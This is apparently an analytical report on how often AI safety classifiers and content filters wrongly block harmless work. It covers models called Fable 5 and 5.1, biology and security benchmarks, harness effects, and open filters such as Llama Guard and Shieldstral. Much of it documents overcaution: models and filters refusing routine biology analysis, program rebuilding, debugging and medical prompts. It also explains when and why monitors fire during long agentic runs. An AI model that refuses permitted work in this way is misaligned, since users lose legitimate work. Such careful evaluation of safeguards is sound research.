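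The company also makes the benchmarks itself, and it probably has a commercial interest in AI companies loosening their filters, because a model that refuses biological data is of little use to its customers. Its blog post gives summary figures without task counts or logs, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages. But the post doesn't read like a campaign, since it praises Fable 5.1's reasoning and lists the kinds of work that the safeguards didn't interfere with.

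Refusals left only seven answered tasks, far too few for the company to say how much Fable 5.1 improved on Claude Opus 5. If Fable 5.1 had got five of the seven right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from 36% to 92%, and that interval doesn't account for the possibility that those seven were unusually easy.

In one of LatchBio's examples, several programs had produced different lists of deletions in a genome. Fable 5.1 counted only the deletions that at least two programs had found, while Opus 5 added all the lists together and greatly overcounted. Such examples suggest that Fable 5.1 has better judgement, but LatchBio chose them because they show a difference between the models.

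### Why one task offers many chances for a block

In each turn of an agent's work, the model issues a command, and the harness runs it and sends the result back in a new request along with the conversation so far. Anthropic's classifiers can check each request and each reply, so an analysis with 20 turns goes through these checks 20 times, whereas an exam question goes through them once. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so each turn can add new material that could trigger the classifiers.

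A harmless request such as "find the cell types in this file" could pass the classifier and still lead to a false positive later. Suppose the agent prints a summary of the file that lists immune genes, a disease label and a column marking which cells carried a virus. From then on, the classifier is processing a conversation about infected human cells.

The timing of the refusals fits this account. On the biosecurity benchmarks, most came almost immediately, and LatchBio infers that the input classifier had reacted to the task description. On the other benchmarks, most came after the work had begun. The typical run that stopped midway had produced about 1,900 tokens of output and run four commands.

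Of the runs that stopped midway, 40% had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on gene activity in individual cells. The company sees this as a sign that the raw data led to the refusals. That is plausible, but the post doesn't include the share of completed runs that opened such a file. If it were 60%, for example, opening one would not appear to raise the risk of refusal.

A block midway through an analysis also wastes more than a block at the start. The user has already paid for the work so far, and a nearly finished analysis counts as a failure under strict scoring. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model to keep the progress.

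### How small risks add up

Suppose each turn has the same probability *q* of a wrongful block, independent of the other turns. The probability that a run of *n* turns hits at least one block is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

| Risk per turn | 10 turns | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

A classifier that wrongly blocks one turn in a hundred would stop most 200-turn runs, though that error rate would seem tolerable in a chat. This may partly explain why Fable 5.1 completed none of the long tasks, but their subject matter could also be a reason.

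Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of benign prompts to predict a protein's structure, 39.2% of those to design a new protein, and 48.3% of those to choose its amino-acid sequence. A protein-design project might involve all three tasks in that order. If refusals were independent, a project that sent one prompt for each task would have about a 28% chance (0.899 × 0.608 × 0.517) of avoiding a refusal.

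Refusals at different stages of a project are probably not independent. If a particular target triggers the safeguards, it may do so at every stage, which would concentrate refusals in the same few projects. In the most favourable case, a project succeeds as often as the stage with the lowest success rate, about 52% of the time. *RefusalBench* cites an earlier test of protein-design agents in which three of six leading models refused every task, and suggests that rates for single prompts may underestimate the effect on a whole project.

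The risk of a refusal during a data analysis also probably varies from turn to turn. Most of the text in each new request has already passed the classifier, so the risk should be highest when new material arrives, such as when the model first reads the data. A median of four commands before a refusal would support this if completed runs usually take dozens, because a constant risk would spread refusals more evenly over the run. LatchBio doesn't report how long completed runs were. If the risk does come mainly from the data, splitting an analysis into shorter sessions would not help much, since each session would have to open the same file.

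### The same model in two harnesses

LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in Pi, an open-source coding agent. Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark. The largest gap was on SpatialBench-Verified, where it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code.

If the runs in Pi and Claude Code covered the same tasks, about a third of them ended in a refusal in Pi that would not have happened in Claude Code. By any standard of what is benign, the safeguards then either blocked acceptable work in Pi or allowed unacceptable work in Claude Code. For routine data analysis, the former is much more likely.

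By the formula above, if runs took the same number of turns in both harnesses, the risk per turn would have to be about 3.7 times as high in Pi to produce this gap. Alternatively, Fable 5.1 may have needed more turns in Pi or printed more of the data. The instructions each harness adds could also matter. If Claude Code adds more text about software, biology makes up a smaller share of the classifier's input.

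Any explanation also has to account for the opposite pattern in Opus 5, which refused more in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark outside biosecurity. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the harness with a fixed adjustment or assume that the developer's own tool causes the fewest blocks.

The company's counting method could explain part of the gap for Fable 5.1. If the company missed automatic switches to an Opus model in Claude Code, the true rate there would be higher than 16.8%. Its advice to turn on fallback suggests that fallback was off in its own runs, but the company doesn't say so in the post.

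The harness can also change how often the model itself refuses. Li and colleagues tested the same models alone and in two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, using harmless questions. Qwen3.5-35B, an open-weight model, refused 16.8% of the questions alone, 13.3% in WebThinker and 88.3% in DeerFlow. DeepSeek-R1 refused 54.7% alone and none in either agent. These refusals probably came from the models themselves, because open-weight models usually run without a provider's filter. The same effect could explain some of the difference between Pi and Claude Code.

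Telling a model that the user is a legitimate scientist may not reduce its refusals of benign prompts, and may even increase them. In a side experiment, *RefusalBench* tested a one-sentence system prompt that described the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher doing approved work. Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%, and Opus 4.7's rose from 91.7% to 100%. The experiment used only 12 prompts, so this amounts to two or three more refused prompts for Sonnet and one for Opus. *RefusalBench* claims that the confidence intervals for Sonnet don't overlap, but the printed ones do, so the increase may be chance.

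## Security test items

Claude Fable 5's classifiers blocked none of the 15 textbook computer-security questions in the anonymous MMLU probe but reportedly blocked all 200 tasks in ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. Each task gives an agent a program's documentation and its binary, the compiled form that a computer can run but a person can't easily read. The agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the programs come from open-source projects and range from small command-line tools such as jq to the SQLite database.

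Anthropic published no ProgramBench score for Fable 5, saying that its cyber classifiers block this whole category of task. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows fallback at 100%. The AI news outlet Machine Heart reports in *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* that the model refused every task, scored zero and still topped the benchmark's ranking. The refusals fit Anthropic's description, but Machine Heart is the only source for the ranking and doesn't explain how a score of zero could come first. Fable 5 may have tied for first. When *ProgramBench* (2026) appeared in May, none of the nine models tested had fully solved a task, so a model that solved nothing would have tied with all nine in a ranking by fully solved tasks.

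Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with the classifiers off, passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many sessions it had for each task. Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. If Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on every task, users would get Opus 4.8's results, which are about five percentage points lower than Mythos 5's.

### Is rebuilding a program an attack?

By two common standards, the ProgramBench blocks are false positives. The source code of every program is already public, so an agent that rebuilds jq reveals nothing new. A specialist reading the tasks would also find no victim, because the agent breaks into nothing and produces an ordinary program. The rules exclude some of an attacker's usual methods. Agents have no decompilers, which turn a binary back into something like source code. The task instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) require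 the agent to work out the program's behaviour solely by running it and reading its documentation.

The blocks are correct under Anthropic's written policy, which covers dual-use security work as well as outright attacks. Reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) is often an early step in finding flaws in closed software. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) cites a catalogue of 1,635 vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, 46.5% of them from vendors that don't release their source code. Defenders also need reverse engineering because, as DAPLab, a Columbia University group that presents the same benchmark, points out, malware and firmware reach analysts as binaries. Vals AI puts the number of new malicious samples for analysts to take apart at about 732,000 a day.

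The policy argument is weak for ProgramBench. Anthropic designed the safeguards to block access to "Mythos-level capabilities", but on this test the fallback model is only about five points behind Mythos 5, so the block withholds very little. The classifier can also check every turn, so it could let an agent experiment with jq and step in if the agent began writing an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. A cautious developer might reply that the skill is the same whatever the binary, and that a classifier can't reliably tell where a binary came from. That may justify some of these blocks, although they would still count as false positives.

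SRE Bench, which tests reverse engineering rather than site reliability engineering, is a harder case. Agents get professional tools, including the decompiler Ghidra and libraries for building exploits. Experts wrote the 19 underlying programs for the test, so there is no real victim here either. But some of the programs are malware, and many of the 262 binaries have protections against analysis, such as encrypted text and deliberately scrambled logic. Both malware analysts and software pirates routinely defeat such protections. With Fable 5.1, a fallback model took part in about three-quarters of the tasks, and specialists could reasonably disagree about how many of those blocks were false positives.

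Fable 5.1 did much better on the tasks it finished alone than the fallback models did on the others, which may be partly because its tasks were easier. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in Vals AI's breakdown by program type, fully solved 66% of the network-protocol tasks but only 8% of the malware tasks. If the classifier blocked malware tasks most often, Fable 5.1 would have been left with easier tasks, but Vals AI doesn't publish the blocks by type.

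### Commands and code rather than concepts

The training data is probably the main reason a classifier would let through a security exam but stop a rewrite of jq. Anthropic collected harmful exchanges about cyberattacks, then added versions that imitate known tricks for getting past safeguards, and attacks from automated testers. It weighted the data towards long agentic tasks, which it considers the route to widespread abuse. An agent that feeds odd inputs to an unfamiliar binary and notes how it responds resembles this material fairly closely, while a question like "What does a buffer overflow overwrite?" (an invented example) doesn't resemble it at all.

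Anthropic's results on ExploitBench fit this explanation. In this benchmark, an agent receives a vulnerable version of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must write a working exploit. The classifier should stop this, and it flagged 407 of 410 runs. But flagging a run took 27 turns on average, even though the agent had its assignment from the first turn. Apparently, the request alone was often not enough to trigger the classifier, and it reacted to the commands and code that followed.

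As with biology agents, a short security test can therefore show few blocks where a long one on the same material shows many. At a constant risk of 1 in 27 per turn, 83% of five-turn runs would finish without a flag, but only about 2% of 100-turn runs would.

Harmful and harmless commands can also be identical. In one internal test of the safeguards, Anthropic used offensive tasks, some as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. Both ransomware and many backup scripts do this. A classifier has to infer the purpose from the rest of the conversation, which in a benchmark may contain little information about it.

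The wording of the task could also contribute to the blocks. The first sentence of the ProgramBench instructions in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* includes the phrase "a reverse-engineering benchmark". An evaluator could test whether this label is partly responsible by removing the sentence and checking whether blocks become less frequent.

Repairing vulnerabilities seems to trigger the classifiers less often, though the evidence is thin. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, tested Fable 5 in Claude Code on 200 real vulnerability-fixing tasks. Its code worked in 59.8% of them but passed the security tests in only 19.0%. Endor Labs (2026) tested the model again in Cursor, another coding tool, and saw no fallback to Opus 4.8, but said it had not adequately checked whether Cursor would have revealed one. If there was no fallback, Fable 5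 could study a known flaw to fix it but could not rebuild jq, even though rebuilding jq is further from an attack.

In 2024, Meta's *CyberSecEval 2* proposed a false refusal rate, the share of borderline but harmless security requests that a model declines. This measure uses single prompts and was designed for the model's own refusals, so it can't detect a classifier that fires on the 27th turn of an agent's work. For Fable 5 and 5.1, Anthropic and Vals AI instead counted the runs in which another model took over.

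### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Most of the tests so far consist entirely of security work. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 practical command-line coding tasks, so it gives a better idea of how often the safeguards interrupt technical work in general. Anthropic ran each task five times with Fable 5. The classifiers interrupted 93 of the 445 runs (20.9%), and Opus 4.8 finished those runs. The figure of about 21% in press reports, including Machine Heart's, comes from this test.

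Anthropic also tested Mythos 5, so the results show how much the classifiers lower performance. The table compares Terminal-Bench with two versions of SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can solve real problems in existing software projects.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5, classifiers off | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
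| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

Fable 5 kept nearly all of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro (10.8 of 11.1 points), but less than a third of it on Terminal-Bench (1.6 of 5.3 points). By this measure, a company that bought Fable 5 for similar command-line work would have gained little over Opus 4.8.

Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in a fifth of the runs should have cost only about 1.1 points (20.9% of 5.3), but the loss was 3.7. If Fable 5 succeeded as often as Mythos 5 in the runs it finished alone, the success rate *f* in the interrupted runs satisfies

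0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × *f* = 84.3,

which gives *f* ≈ 70%. That is well below Opus 4.8's usual 82.7%. As on SRE Bench, the interrupted tasks may be harder, or changing models partway may hurt performance. Chance is a third possibility, since the standard error of the difference between the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scores could be as large as 2.3 points.

The rate can be calculated more directly from Vals AI's figures for Fable 5.1. The 267 "tasks" Vals AI reports must be three runs of each of the 89 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallback and 79.03% under strict scoring, or 227 and 211 passes. The fallback models helped in 23 runs and passed 16 of them (227 minus 211), again 70%. Fable 5.1 passed 211 of the 244 runs it finished alone, or 86%.

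If Fable 5.1 would have done at least as well as the fallback models in those 23 runs, its unfiltered score is between 85.0% and 87.6%. The assisted score is then at most 2.6 points too low, so it reflects the model's ability much better here than on SRE Bench.

The share of interrupted runs fell from 20.9% with Fable 5 to 8.6% with Fable 5.1, a drop of 59%. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports that Anthropic claims a nearly identical 60% reduction in false positives from its cyber safeguards. The match is probably partly luck, because Anthropic and Vals AI used different effort settings and Anthropic had made the cyber classifier stricter in July, between the two tests. The runs are also not independent. If a task that triggers a block once does so every time, the 93 interrupted runs with Fable 5 represent about 19 tasks and the 23 with Fable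 5.1 represent about 8.

Neither company lists the interrupted tasks or gives the category of each block, so both percentages are flag rates, not false positive rates. Some tasks may involve work that Anthropic means to block, and the biology classifier may have caused some of the blocks.

### Where Anthropic draws the line

According to the help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, the cyber classifier targets offensive techniques, such as building exploits, malware or attack tools. The launch announcement also includes the other stages of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving from one machine to another inside a network. The system card adds dual-use activities. For these, Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 with access through its Cyber Verification Program, which is for users with a legitimate defensive purpose.

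Routine security work is supposed to be allowed, but Anthropic warns that users doing it "should expect high fallback rates", which comes close to admitting a high false-positive rate under its own policy. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, told the trade publication CSO that soon after launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on his routine incident response, detection and basic forensics tasks. One tester's account can't establish a rate, but these tasks are defensive, and blocking them is hard to justify except under a very broad reading of "dual-use".

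The July classifier increased the problem. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5, it acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This was the change after which Fable 5's score on Mercor's software test fell from 65.5% to 54.8%, mostly because of debugging tasks. In Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the same test, which allows a rough check on whether fallback alone could have caused the drop. Suppose the newly blocked tasks succeeded at Opus 4.8's average rate and everything else stayed the same. If *b* is the share of newly blocked tasks, then

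65.5(1 − *b*) + 45.3*b* = 54.8,

so *b* is about 53%. Debugging makes up half of the score, so the classifier would have had to block essentially every debugging task. That is hard to believe for a classifier aimed at cyberattacks. More likely, Opus 4.8 is especially weak at debugging, or changing models partway through did damage of its own, as it may have on Terminal-Bench. Random variation between the June and July runs could also have contributed.

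Anthropic relaxed its rules in September with Fable 5.1. ITPro quotes the company's explanation that the 60% reduction came partly from letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. At least some blocks on vulnerability research were correct under the earlier policy but became errors under the new one, so removing them contributed to the reduction. The change helps people who audit software, but it means the 60% doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

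Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) puts the claimed improvement at roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users, which is a fall in the flag rate. There is also a small independent sign of the change in *Agents on Rails*, a test on programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) reported the day after the release that Fable 5.1 "does security work now", and it solved 58 of 63 runs.

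Anthropic's billing rules suggest that cybersecurity blocks are still wrong more often than biology blocks. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in the categories where it says false-positive rates are lowest. As of September 2026, these were biology, distillation (copying the model's abilities into a competing model) and frontier AI development. Such blocks are free in cybersecurity, the only other category on its list of blocked subjects.

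Anthropic presumably counts its blocks on dual-use biology as correct. It could therefore record a lower false-positive rate for biology than for security, even if its classifiers blocked the same share of legitimate requests from virologists and security analysts.

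## Filters from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and other developers

Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta that anyone can download, wrongly flagged 2% of 300 ordinary harmless prompts in *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026). It refused 55% of routine biology tasks in LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. A low false-positive rate on general prompts is therefore a poor guide to the rate on scientific prompts, for other developers' filters as well as Anthropic's. For many of these filters, only the general rate is available.

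### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI checks for dangerous biology in two stages. The first decides whether a request concerns biology, and if it does, the second judges whether it is dangerous. Most harmless requests on other subjects therefore skip the second stage, but a harmless biology question is supposed to reach it and must be recognised there as harmless.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first stage sends 98% of biology questions and 1% of all other questions to the second stage, which wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless requests it receives. The system then blocks 4.9% of harmless biology questions and 0.05% of other harmless questions, so the share of questions blocked is about a hundred times higher on a biology exam than on a history exam. The first stage of Anthropic's 2026 design looks for suspicious exchanges instead, so an ordinary exam question on any subject can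 avoid being sent to the second stage.

Developers often describe such monitors by their recall (the share of harmful requests they catch) and their precision. Neither is a false-positive rate. If a test set contains *H* harmful and *B* benign requests, then

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision)/precision × *H*/*B*.

If a filter's recall and precision are both 90%, its false-positive rate is 10% when half the test requests are harmful and 1.1% when a tenth are. Readers can therefore calculate a false-positive rate from a developer's precision and recall only if they know what share of the test requests were harmful.

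A more direct figure comes from the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues, in which OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of routine biology tasks. That figure covers the whole system, though, and may include blocks by safeguards other than the two-stage monitor. LatchBio, which describes the benchmark as its own work, says the big providers return the same kind of block whichever safeguard caused it.

LatchBio adds that the systems of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the dangerous ones. *BioTIER* explains that the dangerous tasks in that benchmark conceal their hazard, so a filter may flag an honest request for containing the word "Ebola" but miss a disguised dangerous one.

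### Moderation endpoints and cloud filters

Developers can send text to OpenAI's moderation endpoint or Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, which score it for broad kinds of harm. Azure's categories are hate speech, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to *MoJE* (2024). A question about retroviruses fits none of these, although one about lethal doses or stab wounds might.

Waibl and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 2.3% for OpenAI's current endpoint on their 300 harmless prompts, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 4.7%. A system that they list as "analyze-text", probably Azure's, flagged 1.7% in a single run. They chose unambiguously harmless prompts on varied topics and left out borderline cases. The rates are reassuring for a general chatbot, but they don't establish the false-positive rate on scientific questions.

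Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, come closer with a set of medical prompts. For the two services, however, they report only the F1 score, which combines recall and precision:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongly flagged + missed).

OpenAI's endpoint scored 1.0% on the medical prompts and Azure's filter scored 21.7%, but a low score doesn't establish that a filter rarely flags prompts. The percentages in the paper match a set of 393 harmful and 378 benign medical prompts. On that set, OpenAI's endpoint would score 1.0% if it caught two harmful prompts and flagged no benign ones, or if it caught three and wrongly flagged 200. The first is much more likely for a filter with no category for medicine, but only a separate false-positive rate could show which happened.

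*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on harmful prompts and harmless rewrites of them. Azure's filter caught 1.8% of the harmful cybersecurity prompts, and OpenAI's older text endpoint caught 0.4%. Because these two filters miss nearly all the harmful prompts, they probably don't block many of the harmless versions either. OpenAI's newer endpoint caught 46.9%, so an evaluator has more reason to check it for wrongful blocks. Across the benchmark, filters tended to miss harmful prompts rather than flag harmless ones.

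None of these three comparisons has a category for biology or chemistry questions, and nobody seems to have published a false-positive rate on such questions for either service. Evaluators who run a science benchmark through either service have to count the blocks themselves.

### Llama Guard on medicine and security

Llama Guard is a language model that checks text against a list of hazards. The original version, described in *Llama Guard* (2023), received the list and a description of each hazard in its prompt, so developers could change the rules without retraining the model. Meta has since released several versions, across which the false-positive rate rose on one kind of harmless prompt and fell on another.

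Some of the test questions come from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reported the XSTest rates below, and Choi and colleagues later found nearly the same rates. The medical figures are from Choi and colleagues.

| Version | XSTest prompts wrongly flagged | Benign medical prompts wrongly flagged | Harmful medical prompts caught | Caught if the threshold allows 5% false positives |
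|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 15.2% | 0.0% | 25.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 7.6% | 36.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 15.6% | 60.1% | 39.7% |

The first version of Llama Guard wrongly flagged none of the medical prompts and the second flagged more than a third, although XSTest results had suggested that the second would block fewer medical questions. Kang and colleagues found that later versions cover a wider range of hazards. A filter that checks for more kinds of harm has more ways to raise a false alarm.

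OR-Bench, the other common test of over-refusal, is no better at predicting false positives on science questions. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, or 2.2%. Those prompts cover many sensitive subjects, so the rate on a chemistry exam could be much higher or lower.

The results depend heavily on the threshold. At its default setting, Llama Guard 1 flagged 0.0% of benign medical prompts because it seldom flagged anything medical, and it missed three-quarters of the harmful ones. Choi and colleagues also calculated how many harmful prompts each version would catch if its threshold let it wrongly flag 5% of the benign ones (last column of the table). By that measure, Llama Guard 1 was the best of the three versions at telling harmful medical prompts from benign ones.

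Some of the labels may be wrong. Choi and colleagues had one language model write the benign prompts from Wikipedia articles and three others vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Experts checked only the financial prompts, where they agreed closely with the models. No doctor confirmed that the 59 medical prompts counted as false positives for Llama Guard 3 were all harmless.

Meta tested the same version on borderline but harmless security prompts. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the filter wrongly blocked 2% when it checked only the model's answers and 10% when it also checked the prompts. This may be because a question about an attack technique often looks worse than the harmless answer to it. Evaluators should therefore record whether a filter checks prompts, answers or both, as well as its version.

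*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports more recent figures on such prompts for an experimental filter called LADE, tested with six open models on 750 prompts from Meta's earlier security test. LADE wrongly flagged none of the prompts with three of the models and between 8.8% and 12.1% with the other three. On 1,000 health questions, it flagged between 3.1% and 13.7%. These rates exclude the models' own refusals. The results suggest that a single filter can need a separate test for every model it protects, but they don't show how Llama Guard 4 would perform.

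Another experimental filter appears to do much better on exam questions. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that it wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 0.6% of MMLU prompts. But the paper doesn't give separate rates for MMLU's 57 subjects. If the subjects were of equal size, the filter could flag 28% of virology prompts and nothing else, and its overall rate would still be about 0.5%.

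### Specialised filters against general models

A developer can also ask a general-purpose model whether a prompt is harmful, instead of using a specialised filter. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared the two approaches in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, using a benchmark called BELLS. They ran five specialised filters and six general models in January and February 2025.

Neither approach had clearly lower false-positive rates. The specialised filters wrongly flagged between 0.0% and 18.9% of benign prompts, and the general models between 0.7% and 11.5%. GPT-4, with a one-line instruction, flagged 1.5%. Nvidia's filter, NeMo, had the highest rate. It consisted of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, with a more elaborate prompt than GPT-4's.

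LLM Guard, the filter with a false-positive rate of zero, also missed almost every plainly worded harmful request. It was built to detect tricks for getting past safeguards and flagged little else. The false-positive rate counts for half of the BELLS score (as the team explains in a forum post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*), so a filter that flagged nothing would get half marks.

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general models were better overall than specialised filters, mainly because they caught more harmful prompts. Results on the successor benchmark, BELLS-O, partly reverse this. In Waibl and colleagues' 2026 tests, the best specialised filter for screening prompts, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of harmful prompts and flagged none of the 300 benign ones. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.3% of benign ones. Some systems still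 performed poorly, such as Lakera Guard, which flagged 20.3% of the benign prompts.

The difference was larger when Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in the style of an attack. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of them, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. The researchers suggest that many specialised systems react to surface features of attacks, while general models use a broader understanding of the text.

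These false positives could affect exam scores. In two of the attack styles, the real question comes after or among a series of unrelated questions with answers. Lakera Guard and LLM Guard flagged between 41% and 64% of the harmless prompts in these styles. Evaluators often put a few worked examples before each exam question, which produces a similar prompt. The rate may be lower for exams because their examples are at least on the same subject, but an evaluator whose prompts pass through such a detector should also try the questions without examples.

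Neither version of BELLS reports a false positive rate for science questions. Nobody seems to have published one elsewhere for Lakera Guard, NeMo, LLM Guard, LangKit or Meta's Prompt Guard.

### Open filters on routine biology

LatchBio's test provides a rate for biology, but from a small sample. The company took 40 routine tasks and 33 dangerous ones from the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues. It pasted each task's data file into the prompt, because these filters can't open files. It then ran six filters three times on every task and used the majority verdict.

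Five of the six also appear in BELLS-O, although LatchBio may have used different versions of some of them.

| Filter | General benign prompts wrongly flagged, BELLS-O | Routine biology tasks refused, LatchBio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.0% | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0–0.7% | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| WildGuard | 0.3% | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.0% | 11 of 40 (28%) |
| Nemotron | 0.1% | about 12% |

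With only 40 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval for Llama Guard 4 is 40% to 69%. Even the lower limit is about ten times the upper limit for general prompts, so chance can't explain the gap.

The pasted files might explain part of it. Llama Guard 4 often gave "Code Interpreter Abuse" as its reason for flagging a task, and LatchBio suspects it was reacting to the scripts and sequence files. When given long DNA sequences, WildGuard sometimes repeated itself instead of giving a verdict. Exam questions have no such files, so these filters could well block them less often than research tasks.

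LatchBio's other explanation is that disease names trigger refusals. Five of the six filters refused tasks involving a toolkit for editing *Salmonella* genomes, a gene drive against malaria and a study of how a meningitis virus binds. Four refused a task involving an Ebola diagnostic test. These refusals are consistent with that explanation, but LatchBio doesn't report how many tasks with a disease in the name were accepted. Llama Guard 4 accepted the *Salmonella* task. Sending the same tasks with the names replaced would test the explanation better.

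Most of these refusals are false positives if the standard is public availability, because the routine tasks come from published work. The gene drive refusal is more debatable. LatchBio calls the technology a well-known example of dual-use research, and a specialist might accept some caution about a detailed design.

LatchBio gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy. The model, which writes out its reasoning, identified the gene drive as defensive but still refused, on the grounds that a specific engineering design would give meaningful help. On routine tasks, its reasoning was longer when it was wrong (a median of 321 words) than when it was right (202 words).

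The filters' heavy blocking brought little benefit. Llama Guard 4 blocked 25 of the 33 dangerous tasks, more than any other filter, but classified only 43 of all 73 tasks correctly. A filter that accepted every task would have classified 40 correctly. Llama Guard 4 refused 76% of dangerous tasks and 55% of routine ones, a difference that is not statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

Llama Guard 4's stated reasons for refusing are even less accurate. It applied its category for weapons of mass destruction, which includes biological weapons, 34 times on routine tasks and three times on dangerous ones. LatchBio must be counting single runs, since Llama Guard 4 refused only 22 routine tasks. If Llama Guard 4 had blocked tasks only for this reason, it would have stopped 34 of 120 routine runs (28%) and 3 of 99 dangerous ones (3%).

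### Why no threshold can repair Shieldstral

Shieldstral, a filter from the French company Mistral, returns a score, and the user sets the threshold for blocking. According to LatchBio, Mistral released it without giving results for major biosecurity tasks. Shieldstral received the same LatchBio biosecurity policy as gpt-oss-safeguard but still scored the routine tasks higher on average (0.072) than the dangerous ones (0.005).

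Three routine tasks with scores near 1 could account for most of this difference in averages, because all 40 routine scores add up to only about 2.9. The 33 dangerous scores add up to less than 0.2, so Shieldstral would not have flagged any of the dangerous tasks at a cutoff of 0.5.

Lowering the cutoff only makes the filter block tasks further down the ranking, in addition to those with higher scores. If routine tasks have the highest scores, any cutoff low enough to block a threat also blocks those routine tasks.

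LatchBio's results show how badly this works out. Suppose that at some cutoff Shieldstral catches *C* dangerous tasks and wrongly blocks *W* of the 40 routine ones. The number of tasks it gets right is then

*C* + (40 − *W*).

LatchBio found that Shieldstral never got more than 40 tasks right at any cutoff, and that it got the most right when it blocked nothing. At every cutoff, it wrongly blocked at least as many routine tasks as it caught threats. At the most aggressive setting that LatchBio describes, it caught 24% of the threats and refused more than half of the routine tasks.

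A standard measure of a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Shieldstral's AUC was 0.41. With 33 threats and 40 routine tasks, the standard error is about 0.07, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.54. Shieldstral's tendency to score routine tasks above threats may therefore be due to chance, and its scores may be unrelated to danger on these tasks. A threshold would not help in that case either, because it would block about the same share of threats and routine tasks.

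The dangerous tasks, which included disguised pathogen genomes and attempts to evade DNA order screening, were also unusually hard to recognise. Shieldstral might rank openly dangerous requests correctly, in which case a cutoff might work for them. That would not reduce the *Salmonella* toolkit's risk of being blocked, since that task had the highest score of all 73.

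## How evaluators estimate false-positive rates, and how the cases compare

LatchBio could test Shieldstral at every cutoff because the filter returns its score. Anthropic's API returns only the outcome, so evaluators have to estimate Claude Fable 5's false-positive rate indirectly. They can send the same items to a different model, compare Fable 5 with the same model running without its classifiers, ask specialists to label the items, or count the blocks in the logs, but none of these methods is enough by itself.

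### Sending the same items to another model

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions through the same software, while Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43. A broken script or a network fault is therefore an unlikely cause, since either would probably have stopped some of Opus 4.8's answers too. The comparison also shows that the blocks were avoidable, in the sense that Anthropic let another of its models answer the same questions.

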